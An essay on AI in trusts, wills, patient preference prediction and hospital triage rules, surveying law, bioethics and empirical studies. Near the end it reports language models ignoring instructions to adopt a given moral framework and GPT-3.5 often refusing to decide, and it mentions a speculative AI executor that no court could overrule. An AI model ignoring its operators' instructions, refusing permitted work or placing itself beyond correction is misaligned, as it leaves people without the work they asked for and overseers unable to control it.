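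*Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of Beryl Buck, who left a fortune to help the needy in one Californian county. The trust's value rose sharply after her death, and the trustees considered helping people in other counties too. The courts had to work out what she would have wanted, which they could have learned from a model of her.

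Murphy thinks current American law doesn't allow software to be a trustee, since most states require a person or a body such as a bank. His workaround is to appoint a company as trustee, with rules that require its human manager to follow the AI's directions. He describes the manager as a safeguard against errors. If the AI never erred, the manager would have nothing to do, and the AI's output would settle every decision. In a more cautious version, the AI only advises a human trustee.

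Brown, in *AI and trusteeship*, argues that under English law too, trustees may use AI for operational tasks, such as keeping records, but may not let it exercise their discretion. Some of his reasons concern AI's ability. In one case, a widow's heir wanted her 46/80 of the shares in a company. These would have given him control of the company, which made them worth more than 46/80 of the total value. To be fair to the other beneficiaries, the trustees had to sell the shares on the open market. Brown considers such judgments beyond AI's current capabilities. An accurate system would presumably account for the value of a controlling stake, so this reason will cease to apply as systems improve.

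Brown's other reasons would still apply. Trustees can delegate only to a legal person who can bear responsibility, and an AI system is not one. Brown also holds that trusteeship depends on human conscience, but he reports two other views. Anselmo Reyes thinks AI could become an acceptable trustee if assisted by human "protectors". Aleksei Gudkov compares AI to a "quasi-person" that could have fiduciary duties, which are duties to put someone else's interests first. A legislature could remove the obstacle to delegation by creating a new kind of legal person or by making somebody else answerable. Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that courts can already make somebody else answerable, by holding whoever deploys the system to fiduciary duties. Erskine (2026), in *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, worries that family businesses are adopting AI while trust law is changing.

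If the law allowed it, the settlor would be the obvious person to authorise an AI trustee, because the money is hers and she creates the trust by an act of will. Her case is therefore much stronger than the carer's. But even a perfect model of the settlor would cover only part of what a trustee must decide. Trustees must treat the beneficiaries fairly, and the settlor might have favoured the grandchild who flattered her. Even if the model predicted this correctly, the trustees would still have to consider what each grandchild needs.

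A long-lived model also changes how the living decide. *The Fifth Inheritance* (Annino, 2026) imagines a family council that asks an AI model of the grandmother for her view, and the room falls silent when it answers. Annino writes that what matters then is "whether anyone feels free to disagree", not whether the answer is accurate. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) is a speculative design for an AI executor that no court could overrule. Hu and Long recall that Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial* survives only because his friend Max Brod refused to burn the manuscripts as Kafka had asked. Under English law, the beneficiaries of a trust can generally agree to end it if they are all adults with capacity and together own everything in it. They could therefore dismiss an AI trustee even if it was right about all the settlor's wishes.

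### Who could let an output replace a will

The executor can't replace the will with the model's report, because his authority comes from the will. The model's developer has no authority over the estate. Only a few people or bodies could plausibly authorize using the report in place of the will.

The man could have tried to give the model's report authority himself. Suppose his 2019 will had said, "I leave my estate to whoever the model reports that I want to have it when I die." That would have been an act of will, and the report would matter because he had chosen to rely on it. A court might still refuse to enforce the clause, since it would let him change his will every week without a signature or a witness. He would probably do better to leave the estate to a trustee with power to choose who receives it, and ask the trustee to consult the model.

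A court can make someone's will in one unusual situation, when a living adult lacks the capacity to make one. The Mental Capacity Act gives this power to England's Court of Protection, which must decide in the person's best interests and take account of his past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. An accurate model could be very good evidence of these. The will would still take effect because the court made it, and the court could weigh other things against his wishes. This power couldn't help the carer, because the man is dead and nobody claims that he lacked capacity.

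A legislature could go further when people leave no will. The law currently divides their estates by fixed rules, and Aksoy describes two theories behind them. The rules either approximate what the dead person would have chosen (the "presumed will" theory) or reflect what he owed his dependants (the "duty" theory). They are poor approximations of people's wishes. Aksoy cites research finding that most modern rules match the preferences of only 31.9 per cent of people, and in many legal systems an unmarried partner gets nothing.

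The alternative to an accurate model here is a crude guess about the average person, not anything the dead person did, so the case for using the model is strong, at least for people who signed up for it while alive. Applying it to everyone by default would be harder to justify, because many people would not want software to read their messages for this purpose, and a child or spouse may have a claim on the estate whatever the dead person wanted. Fixed rules also have the advantage that anyone can look them up beforehand.

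### The sister and the carer

While her brother was alive, the sister had no right to inherit, and he could have cut her out at any time without giving a reason. She did not have to deserve the money either. Her claim depends entirely on the will, but once he died, other people had to respect that claim. Taking the estate from her because of a report about his state of mind would deprive her of something he gave her and never took back.

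The carer may have more than a wish to rely on. In *Thorner v Major* (2009), the House of Lords upheld a man's claim to a farm where he had worked unpaid for nearly thirty years, because its owner, a relative, had led him to expect to inherit it. The owner had left no valid will. If the man in the will case made the carer a similar promise and she gave up paid work because of it, she might have a good claim of her own. And if the sister had promised her brother to pass the estate on to the carer, an English court could hold her to it. The model's report might help to prove either promise. But the carer's entitlement would come from the man's promise and what she gave up because of it, or from what the sister agreed to, and she might have neither.

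The two women could also ask an AI system to settle their dispute. Kessler's *Can AI be an arbitrator?* argues that England's Arbitration Act 1996 would probably not recognise an AI arbitrator's decision, but that people could still agree by contract to let an AI determine the outcome. But Victoria Haneman's Jotwell review (2025) of an article by Lee-ford Tritt on AI and trust disputes notes that emotions run high when family and money mix, and that AI may not be ideal for such cases. Siblings sometimes go to court over a clock, and an accurate decision wouldn't necessarily help with the emotions involved.

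The simplest way for the carer to inherit is for the sister to give her the money. In England, a beneficiary can redirect her inheritance by signing a deed of variation. If she signs within two years of the death, the gift can count as her brother's for inheritance tax. The sister may believe the model completely and decide she ought to do what he wanted. She may instead keep the money because she nursed him through an earlier illness, or because she needs it.

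## Currency of information and changes of mind

A will can still count after it stops matching a person's wishes, because the person signed it and never revoked it. Most AI outputs are not signed by the person they describe. They matter only as information, so anyone who acts on one needs it to be accurate at that time, not just when the system produced it.

Suppose a bank's system correctly reports on Monday that a borrower is two months behind on her loan. She pays on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the bank sends debt collectors. The report is still true of Monday, but the facts changed before the bank acted.

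People also change their minds. In 2001 a young Jehovah's Witness in England signed a document refusing blood transfusions. By 2003, when she was unconscious in hospital, she was engaged to a Muslim and had promised to take up his faith. In *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust*, the High Court allowed the doctors to give her blood, although the document had correctly recorded what she wanted two years earlier.

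A model can also go out of date while the patient and her wishes stay the same. In June 2020 the RECOVERY trial in the United Kingdom found that dexamethasone, a steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators from about 41 to 29 per cent. A model trained on that spring's patients could have been well calibrated in May and far too pessimistic by August, because hospitals had started to use the drug. In the bed case, a patient could lose the bed because of that error.

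The bank only had to look at the account again, and a hospital can compare its model's recent predictions with what happened to the patients. But a change of mind may not appear in any record. The usual way to find out is to ask, and some patients can't answer.

### Directives and substituted judgment

Someone who may lose the ability to decide can write an advance directive, a document listing the treatments she would accept or refuse. She can also appoint a person to decide for her. In England a valid refusal binds her doctors if it covers the situation, though she must put a refusal of life-saving treatment in writing and sign it before a witness. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a refusal can go out of date. It lapses if she has done anything "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision. It also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something she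 did not anticipate has happened and would have affected her decision.

Most people never write an advance directive, and those who do often fail to foresee the choice their doctors face. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped, leaving her brain without oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She never wrote down her wishes, and her husband and her parents can't agree on whether she would want the feeding to continue.

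When a patient cannot decide, a surrogate, usually a close relative, decides for her. In many countries the surrogate must use substituted judgment, choosing as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual part, what the patient would decide in these circumstances if she could, and a moral part, the assumption that this is the right thing to do. An accurate model could take over the factual part, but the moral assumption would still need a defence. Torke, Alexander and Lantos (2008), in *Substituted Judgment*, think the standard's moral basis is unsound. The main alternative is to do what is best for the patient overall.

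A surrogate may remember a view that the patient has since dropped. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim, which found that most patients kept the same preferences about end-of-life care over time and as their health changed, but about 30 per cent changed them unpredictably. A model might therefore correctly predict what care a healthy woman now wants if she falls ill, yet be wrong about what she will want once she is ill.

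### Margo

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin based the best-known example of this problem on Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who had visited her, described her in 1991 as one of the happiest people he had ever known. She painted, and she said she was reading mysteries, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document saying that if she developed Alzheimer's, she refused treatment for any other life-threatening illness. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

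Dworkin thought that respect for Margo's autonomy required doctors to withhold life-saving treatment. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal or a song, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole a good one. Margo, who has dementia, can still enjoy herself, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so the view she held when competent still stands. If she believed then that years of dementia would spoil the life she had made, treating her goes against her critical interests as well as her autonomy. Dworkin accepted that people might find it unforgivable to let a happy woman die, but he thought that if they treated her for that reason, they would have to admit they were overriding her autonomy.

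The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, replying in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), doubted that most people plan their lives as a whole in the way Dworkin's argument requires, since many take things as they come and care a good deal about how their days feel. A healthy person may also have a false picture of dementia. Someone who writes a directive ten years ahead lacks the safeguards of a patient refusing an operation tomorrow, who has a doctor to correct her mistakes and can still change her mind tonight. Dresser also raised the possibility, drawn from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity, that dementia can leave the later patient with too little in common with the person who signed the directive to be bound by it. Her argument did not depend on that claim, because she thought the state could protect a patient who plainly gains from being alive, whatever that patient had once signed.

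Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) challenged Dworkin's description of the patients. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's still value things and don't merely enjoy them, even if they need help to act on their values. If Margo is one of them, she has a current view of her own, and doctors have reason to respect it.

Dworkin and Dresser would want different outputs from a model. A model trained on what Margo wrote at 45 could correctly indicate that she would refuse the antibiotics. Another could correctly classify her as content from her face and voice today. A third could predict what she would have chosen at 45 if she had known how content she would be. These outputs don't contradict one another, so greater accuracy would not help a doctor choose between them.

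The choice is easier for S, the woman in the vegetative state, because she has no present view that could compete with the one she held before her heart stopped. A model should report that earlier view. Margo still responds to the world, and it matters what she did when she was competent. In Dworkin's story she signed a refusal. If she signed nothing, and a model infers from old emails that she would have refused, the argument for letting her die is much weaker. Dworkin could reply that her critical interests don't depend on whether she signed anything. But plenty of people say at 45 that they would rather be dead than demented and never do anything about it, and a guess about which of them meant it seems a poor reason to withhold antibiotics from a woman who is enjoying her life.

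### Predicting what a patient would choose

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, experiences and values, and ask what treatment they would want in various imagined situations. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which preferences. When a patient lost capacity, doctors would enter her characteristics and receive the probability that she would want each option. For S, the output might show that most young women of her background would not want artificial feeding to continue.

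Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version. They would fine-tune a large language model, or train it further, on material by or about one person, such as her emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. The model might predict that S would want the feeding to continue even though most women like her would not. It would also predict how strongly she held each preference and how she would want others to make the decision, including how far to involve her family. If she had asked the developers to leave out social media posts more than a decade old because the posts no longer reflected her, the developers should do so.

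*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a personalised predictor may be more current than the alternatives. The predictor could use information from the weeks before the patient lost capacity, when her relatives might not have seen her, while a directive may be many years old. The group had not finished a detailed prototype by April 2026.

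### Surrogates and models compared

Relatives' accuracy is a low standard for a predictor to beat. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies in which people said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates tried to guess the answers. Across 19,526 paired responses from 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed her preferences with them beforehand.

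Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, tested the idea with a survey of 1,811 older people in Switzerland. They trained three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic data, one used information likely to be in medical records, and one added more detail about personal preferences. The researchers trained each model on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups until everyone had been in a test group. All three models predicted participants' preferences more accurately than their own partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent.

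That is less impressive than it sounds. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences* reports that 65.2 per cent of people in another sample from the same Swiss survey wanted resuscitation. If the two samples are similar, answering "yes" for everybody would have been right about 65 per cent of the time.

Only 9.3 per cent of the people in that other sample correctly judged how often a 70-year-old survives resuscitation outside a hospital, and those who overestimated the odds were more likely to want resuscitation. A model could therefore perfectly predict a preference that a short talk with a doctor would have changed. Whoever builds the model has to decide whether it should predict the uninformed answer or the informed one.

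Two studies have tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, on synthetic patients generated from real patients' answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used 50 synthetic cancer patients, each of whom made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health, and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. With only five examples, its accuracy was 53 per cent, barely better than chance.

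The same group reported better results at a conference in May 2026. In Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, GPT-4 predicted which of two donor kidneys each of 605 synthetic patients would accept. It was right 75.5 per cent of the time after seeing one of the patient's earlier choices and 80.0 per cent after seeing five. Newer models may do better. But synthetic patients follow the statistical pattern that generated them, and real patients may choose less predictably.

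None of these figures comes from patients who had lost capacity, and it is hard to see how one could. Earp and colleagues point out that a patient who dies can't confirm the prediction, and one who recovers may have been changed by the illness and give a different answer than she would have before. Researchers therefore have to test predictors on people who can still speak for themselves, and even those people are not perfectly consistent. When Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) built AI models of more than 1,000 people from long interviews, the models reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as the people themselves did two weeks later.

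### Bare statistics

Suppose predictors become extremely accurate. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, imagines that you have written a detailed directive refusing palliative care in exactly the condition you are now in. The hospital's ethics board finds that 99.94 per cent of people with your demographic characteristics prefer to receive palliative care. The board concludes that you were mistaken about your preferences, and the doctors give you the care.

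Sharadin stresses that nobody proposes to use predictors like this, but he asks what your complaint would be if someone did. You couldn't complain that you are less likely to get what you want, he argues, because people do misjudge their own preferences, and the statistics could be strong enough to outweigh your word. He also rules out a wish to see the directive followed for its own sake, which he thinks would be a bit odd. If you still feel wronged, he suggests, your complaint resembles that of the Blue Bus Company when a court holds it liable because of its market share.

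Sharadin offers two explanations. One is that the board treats your preferences as if your age, sex and education had produced them, when you formed them for reasons of your own. The other is that nothing is wrong and the practice only sounds insulting. Suppose a guest brings wine to a dinner because the host listens to National Public Radio, an American broadcaster, and its listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. The host may feel stereotyped, but the guest need not think that listening to the radio caused her preference, and she has no reason to mind once he explains. Sharadin leans towards this second explanation, but he concludes only that anyone who thinks bare statistics are a problem in court should also worry about them in hospital.

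Sharadin too quickly sets aside the best explanation, which is that a directive is a decision as well as evidence of what its author prefers. A person can want the final say over her own body without valuing documents in particular. On this explanation, the board would wrong you even if it relied on a brain scan instead of statistics.

The comparison with the courts is weaker when there is no directive to override. The argument from incentives does not apply, because nobody is trying to deter S from wanting the wrong treatment. A court also starts from the presumption that the defendant is not liable, while predictors are meant for cases in which neither medical considerations nor the patient's known wishes favour one option. The worry about Sensitivity still applies. A predictor that used only demographic data would give the same output even if S disagreed with most women like her. A personalised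 predictor could give a different one, because her disagreement would probably have shown up in what she wrote.

### Respecting someone as a chooser

Another objection is that acting on a prediction, even a correct one, does not respect the patient. In *Messy autonomy*, John (2018) finds it troubling to rely on predictors in life-or-death cases. Earp and colleagues associate him with the demanding view that others should decide for a patient using only reasons and evidence that she would have used herself. S would hardly have reasoned, "Most women of my age refuse this, so I refuse it."

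A personalised predictor answers part of this objection because it can cite the patient's own words. Earp and colleagues give the example of a model that finds an email from June 1990, in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate. Relatives can read the email and judge it for themselves, even if critics are right that a language model doesn't understand his reasons. They should worry more about the email's age, since he has had 36 years to change his mind.

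However good the evidence, the patient still hasn't chosen. BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) argues that respecting autonomy involves more than delivering the "right" treatment, and defends predictors on other grounds, such as honouring a patient's identity and easing the burden on her family. This seems correct, but it doesn't favour relatives over predictors, because S isn't choosing when her husband guesses what she would have wanted either.

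Earp and colleagues report a suggestion to have a predictor fill in a draft directive while the patient is still competent, so that she can correct and approve it. Her approval would turn the prediction into a decision, just as a testator's signature turns a draft written by software into his will. Reviewing the draft would also give her a regular occasion to notice that her views have changed.

### Helping a surrogate or replacing one

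In *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence*, Hubbard and Greenblum (2020) make the strongest case for replacing relatives with an algorithm. They would give an accurate algorithm sole authority if an adult patient has appointed nobody to decide, has left no directive on the matter, and has left enough data to infer her values, unless she would not have wanted an algorithm to decide. They argue that relatives get to decide mainly because they know the patient best and are motivated to do what she would want. But relatives may be exhausted or grieving, or may confuse their own wishes with hers. If an algorithm can infer her wishes more accurately and avoids these problems, then by the same reasoning it should decide.

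Their argument works against anyone who defends relying on relatives only because they guess accurately. Shalowitz and colleagues similarly thought the 68 per cent figure undermined that defence, and they called for research into whether surrogates bring benefits unrelated to accuracy.

Involving families may be beneficial because many people want their family to be there and take part. But families can't have unlimited authority. No hospital should let relatives refuse a short treatment that would give an unconscious 30-year-old another fifty good years, unless there is strong evidence that he would have refused it himself.

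Patients' views favour using predictors as evidence. In a 2016 survey by Wendler and colleagues, 54 per cent of patients wanted their family to receive the prediction if it would make surrogates more accurate. Another 18 per cent wanted doctors to follow the prediction unless the family objected. Only 7 per cent wanted doctors to follow it over the family's objection, and 15 per cent did not want anyone to use a predictor. If someone in the 7 per cent stated that preference in advance, a hospital would have a good reason to let the prediction decide. Giving an algorithm sole authority over everyone else's treatment would impose a process most of them did not want, even when it chose the treatment they wanted.

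A surrogate can also have recent information that the model lacks. If S told her husband the night before she collapsed that she had changed her mind about life support, he may be the only person who knows. If doctors only give the family the prediction, he can disregard it. If doctors follow the prediction unless the family objects, he can still stop them, but only if he objects in time. Under Hubbard and Greenblum's proposal, what she told him would affect the decision only if somebody entered it into the algorithm.

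The case for letting a predictor decide is stronger when a patient has nobody to speak for her and has left no record of her wishes. But Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, notes that someone must still choose which information goes into the model and how much each item counts, and that more than one choice may be reasonable. Two sound models could recommend different treatments for the same patient, and the hospital would have to pick one.

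### Checking again before acting

European law gives people some protection against decisions based on old information. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct without delay any data that is inaccurate, given the purpose for which they use it.

In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data can include opinions and assessments about a person, and that their accuracy depends on why they were collected. A wrong answer in an exam is accurate data because it shows what the candidate knew that day. By the same reasoning, a hospital may keep a note that a patient refused dialysis in 2019 as a record of her decision at the time. But if staff use the note to decide whether she gets dialysis today,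 they need to know whether she still refuses.

The duty is less clear when a model's patterns go out of date, because every entry about the patient may still be correct. But the survival estimate is probably personal data too, and a hospital that knows its estimates have become too pessimistic would struggle to defend them as accurate. The regulation does not cover the dead, so it would not protect the man in the will case.

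Article 5 does not expressly require a fresh check before each decision. A hospital that adopted such a rule would first need to know how old the information behind an output is. A prediction made today from emails a patient wrote in 2015 describes, at best, the patient as she was in 2015. The hospital would then look for new test results and ask the patient or, if she could not answer, whoever spent time with her most recently. It would delay treatment if that were safe and she might recover enough to decide. It would have to test the model separately against recent outcomes, because talking to a patient will not reveal that a new drug has changed the odds. Someone would also need the power to stop the decision if a check revealed a problem.

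How often to check information depends on how quickly it goes out of date. An account balance can go out of date in an afternoon. Patients' decisions may last longer. If 1 per cent of patients changed their minds each month and none changed back, a report that was correct for all of them at the start would still be correct for about 89 per cent after a year (0.99 to the power of 12) and about 55 per cent after five years.

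Once a patient's heart has stopped, there is no time to check her wishes about resuscitation, so staff would have to ask her when she arrives and again when her condition changes. In other emergencies, doctors often treat first and find out more later, and the judge in the 2003 transfusion case held that doubts about whether a refusal still stood should be resolved in favour of preserving life. That is usually sensible, because doctors can stop a treatment but can't reverse a death. But a transfusion can't be undone either, so if a Jehovah's Witness has not changed her mind, keeping her alive while the hospital checks may mean giving her the treatment she refused.

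## Competence and the choice of who is treated first

When doctors cannot find out in time what a patient wants, they can often treat him and ask later. That doesn't help when two patients need the same bed, because treating one means turning the other away. Many people would want the choice between the two patients to be made by whoever judges such matters best.

Competence does not give someone jurisdiction, the legal power to judge a matter. A surgeon who gave up her licence on Friday is just as skilled on Monday, but she may no longer operate. A newly qualified doctor can be in charge of a ward at night even if several of the nurses have better judgment.

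Lawmakers can lack jurisdiction too. In 2022 the German parliament passed a rule for hospitals that ran short of intensive care because of an infectious disease. It required doctors to choose between patients by their current, short-term chance of survival, without holding age or disability against anyone. In November 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court announced that the rule was void because the federal parliament had no power to make it. The court did not have to decide whether the rule was a good one.

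Competence in the bed case includes skill at predicting and skill at weighing claims. A doctor may estimate survival very well but keep favouring patients whose relatives shout at her, while a hospital ethicist who weighs claims carefully may be unable to read a blood test. Weighing is harder to check than prediction, but a hospital can present a judge with the same two patients in a different order and see whether the answer changes. A model might do better than tired doctors on that test, but two perfectly consistent judges can still choose different patients.

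### One bed, two patients

Suppose patient A is 30 and patient B is 70. A's chance of surviving is 0.9 with the bed and 0.7 without it. B's is 0.5 with the bed and 0.1 without it. If they survive, A can expect to live another 50 years and B another 15. Assume all these figures are accurate.

| Rule | Patient A | Patient B | Who gets the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of survival with the bed | 0.9 | 0.5 | A |
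| Largest gain in the chance of survival | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | B |
| Lowest chance of survival without the bed | 0.7 | 0.1 | B |
| Most expected years of life gained | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0.4 × 15 = 6 | A |
| Equal chances | 0.5 | 0.5 | Whoever wins the toss |

If a hospital faced a hundred such pairs, it could expect 120 survivors by always choosing the older patient and 100 by always choosing the younger one. But the younger patients have more years ahead of them, so choosing them would add 400 years of life in total, even though 20 fewer patients would survive.

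The rule that ranks patients only by their chance of survival with the bed is hard to defend here, because A will probably live without it. The rule makes more sense for ventilators in a pandemic, when patients who don't get one nearly always die. If the chance of surviving without treatment is zero, the gain from treatment equals the chance of surviving with it, so the two rules always produce the same ranking. That justification would not apply if a hospital copied a ventilator protocol for its ordinary intensive-care beds.

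Choosing between saving more lives and saving more years of life is harder. A is 30 and B is 70. The economist Alan Williams argued that people who have not yet had a "fair innings" deserve some priority, which would favor A. But B may want to go on living just as much as A does. The philosopher John Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), said he would toss a coin even between saving one stranger and saving five, to give each person an equal chance. Tossing a coin between A and B would make the survival estimates irrelevant.

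Small choices within a rule can also decide who gets the bed. Health economists often count a future year of life for less than a present one. At a discount of 3.5 per cent a year, the rate England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence normally uses to assess treatments, A's expected gain is about 4.7 years and B's is 4.6. At 4 per cent, A's is 4.3 and B's is 4.4, so B gets the bed. The patients' medical prospects are the same in both cases, and a doctor could not work out which discount rate to use by getting better at predicting survival.

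### Who may choose the rule

The doctor on duty has to decide which patient to treat first, but that doesn't entitle her to set the rule for deciding. If every doctor used her own rule, whether a patient lived could depend on which doctor was on duty.

In a public health service, the legislature, or a health authority acting under its laws, has the best claim to choose the rule for who is treated first. It answers to the people who pay for the beds and may one day need one, and it can decide before anyone knows who the patients will be. Doctors' professional bodies can advise on what would work, and hospitals can settle details that the rule leaves open, but the company that supplies the software has no claim to choose. The general law also sets limits. In England, for example, a hospital that ranked patients by expected years of life would have to justify this under the Equality Act 2010,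 which bans age discrimination in services unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If nobody has adopted a rule, the doctor has to decide as best she can.

In 2015, New York State published voluntary guidelines for allocating ventilators to save the most lives. Staff would sort patients into colour-coded groups by how likely they were to survive, and choose at random if a group had more patients than there were ventilators. Someone other than the treating doctor would decide who got one. The guidelines were crude, and a doctor could easily imagine cases they handled badly. But anyone could read them and object before an emergency.

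A hospital could instead give a language model both patients' records and ask who should get the bed. If it answers "B", which is also what the largest-gain rule recommends, the hospital still doesn't know whether the model followed that rule or put the sickest patient first. Staff could try to find out by changing one figure at a time and seeing when the answer changes, though the answer might also depend on how they worded the question. If the supplier updates the model, its rule may change without anyone at the hospital noticing.

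A model trained on doctors' past choices has a similar problem. It may copy those choices accurately, including ones that nobody would defend in public. The hospital would then have a rule that no one had adopted, even though doctors with the authority to decide made every choice in the training data.

### Language models in moral dilemmas

Engel describes an experiment that tested four language models, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral, on three moral dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy person off a footbridge. In the third, a triage dilemma, saving five patients means sacrificing another who would otherwise certainly survive. All four models were more willing than human participants to pull the lever. Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice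 one person in the other two dilemmas, while the other three models were quite willing.

The triage dilemma, which involves sacrificing a healthy patient, differs from choosing whether A or B gets the only bed. A and B both need treatment, and giving the bed to one does not take away something that was keeping the other alive. A model that refuses to sacrifice a healthy patient might still rank A and B by expected survival. But the results suggest that two hospitals could get different moral rules by buying from different suppliers, perhaps because one product was cheaper.

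A hospital could try to solve this by telling the model which rule to follow. Engel and his colleagues instructed the models to use utilitarian reasoning, in which only consequences count, or deontological reasoning, in which some acts are wrong even if they save more lives, or to balance the two. The instructions worked well on Gemini and somewhat on Mistral. They hardly changed Llama's answers, and it was difficult to get Claude to decide on utilitarian grounds.

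*Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) had earlier put 41 such dilemmas to three OpenAI models. GPT-4 was strongly utilitarian and practically ignored instructions to reason otherwise. GPT-o3-mini followed the deontological instruction but would not balance the two approaches, and GPT-3.5 often refused to decide. The much newer models released since then may follow instructions better.

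If language models followed instructions more reliably, it would be easier to put a chosen rule into practice, but somebody would still have to choose the rule. Engel and colleagues argue that democratically legitimate bodies should make that choice, not the designers of language models. They also point out that legal systems differ on whether lives may be weighed against each other. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the government to shoot down a hijacked aircraft to protect people in a building, while some common-law courts have been more willing to weigh lives. A model that applied one fixed view everywhere would therefore conflict with the law somewhere, however well it reasoned.

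### The British liver score

People may not understand what the rule will do even when it is written down. Before 2018, the United Kingdom offered donated livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre allocated them by its patients' estimated need. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the national scheme that replaced this system. For most patients, the scheme uses a Transplant Benefit Score, which is the difference between how long they would probably survive after a transplant and how long they would probably survive on the waiting list. This is much like the largest-gain rule in the bed case. According to agediscrimination.info, the score takes account of 21 factors about the patient and seven about the donor.

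Younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60, according to TechInformed, which cites a BBC report of NHS figures. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

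This is surprising, because the scheme is meant to find the patient whose life a transplant would extend the most, and young people usually have the most years to gain. It happens because the score counts only five years of survival, so a 30-year-old who would live another 40 years with a new liver gets credit for five at most. Since most transplant patients of any age survive for much of that five-year period, the score depends heavily on how soon a patient would die without a transplant. This is why TechInformed can describe the algorithm as favouring people who are likely to die sooner.

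The same five-year limit would reverse the result of the years-gained rule in the bed case. A's expected gain would fall from ten years to one (0.2 × 5), and B's from six years to two (0.4 × 5), so B would get the bed. A would come first only if the hospital counted gains over more than 30 years. Statisticians may have good reason to prefer a short period, because predictions become less reliable further ahead, but their choice also affects who gets treated.

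Some criticism of the score concerns mistakes. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) questioned particular outputs and stressed the importance of transparency. Correcting those outputs would not remove the five-year limit.

There is a serious case for the scheme, although critics have called for changes. Younger patients already waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info. After the change, more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, but death rates became similar across age groups and fewer people died soon after joining the waiting list. That could reasonably be called a success if the aim is to give patients of every age the same chance of surviving the wait, but not if it is to save the most years of life.

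NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that introduced the algorithm, had a much better claim to choose the rule than a software company would have. But people can object to a rule only if they can tell what it does, and few would guess from the name "Transplant Benefit Score" that the score doesn't count anything after five years. Before adopting a rule, a health authority could publish examples of how it would rank patients of different ages.

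### What models can predict in an emergency

Recent studies give good reason to think that models can outperform clinicians at some of the predictions used in emergency care.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced doctors on 79 real cases from a Boston emergency department. The model and the doctors suggested diagnoses at three stages of care, using the information available at each stage. Two other doctors scored the suggestions and could rarely tell which came from a machine. At the first assessment, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8 per cent of cases, compared with 54.4 and 48.1 per cent for the doctors. By admission, when more information was available, o1 had risen to 79.7 per cent and the doctors to 75.9 and 68.4 per cent.

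The journal *Science* published a later version in April 2026. That version covered 76 patients and relied on written records alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Hoodline (2026) reports that at the first assessment the model scored about 67 per cent and the doctors 55 and 50 per cent.

Naming a disease does not establish who should be treated first. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are often about triage, immediate treatment and where to send the patient, rather than diagnosis. In a separate test with practice cases, they measured what share of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on each list of possible diagnoses. A preview version of o1 included a median of 92 per cent, not significantly more than doctors did.

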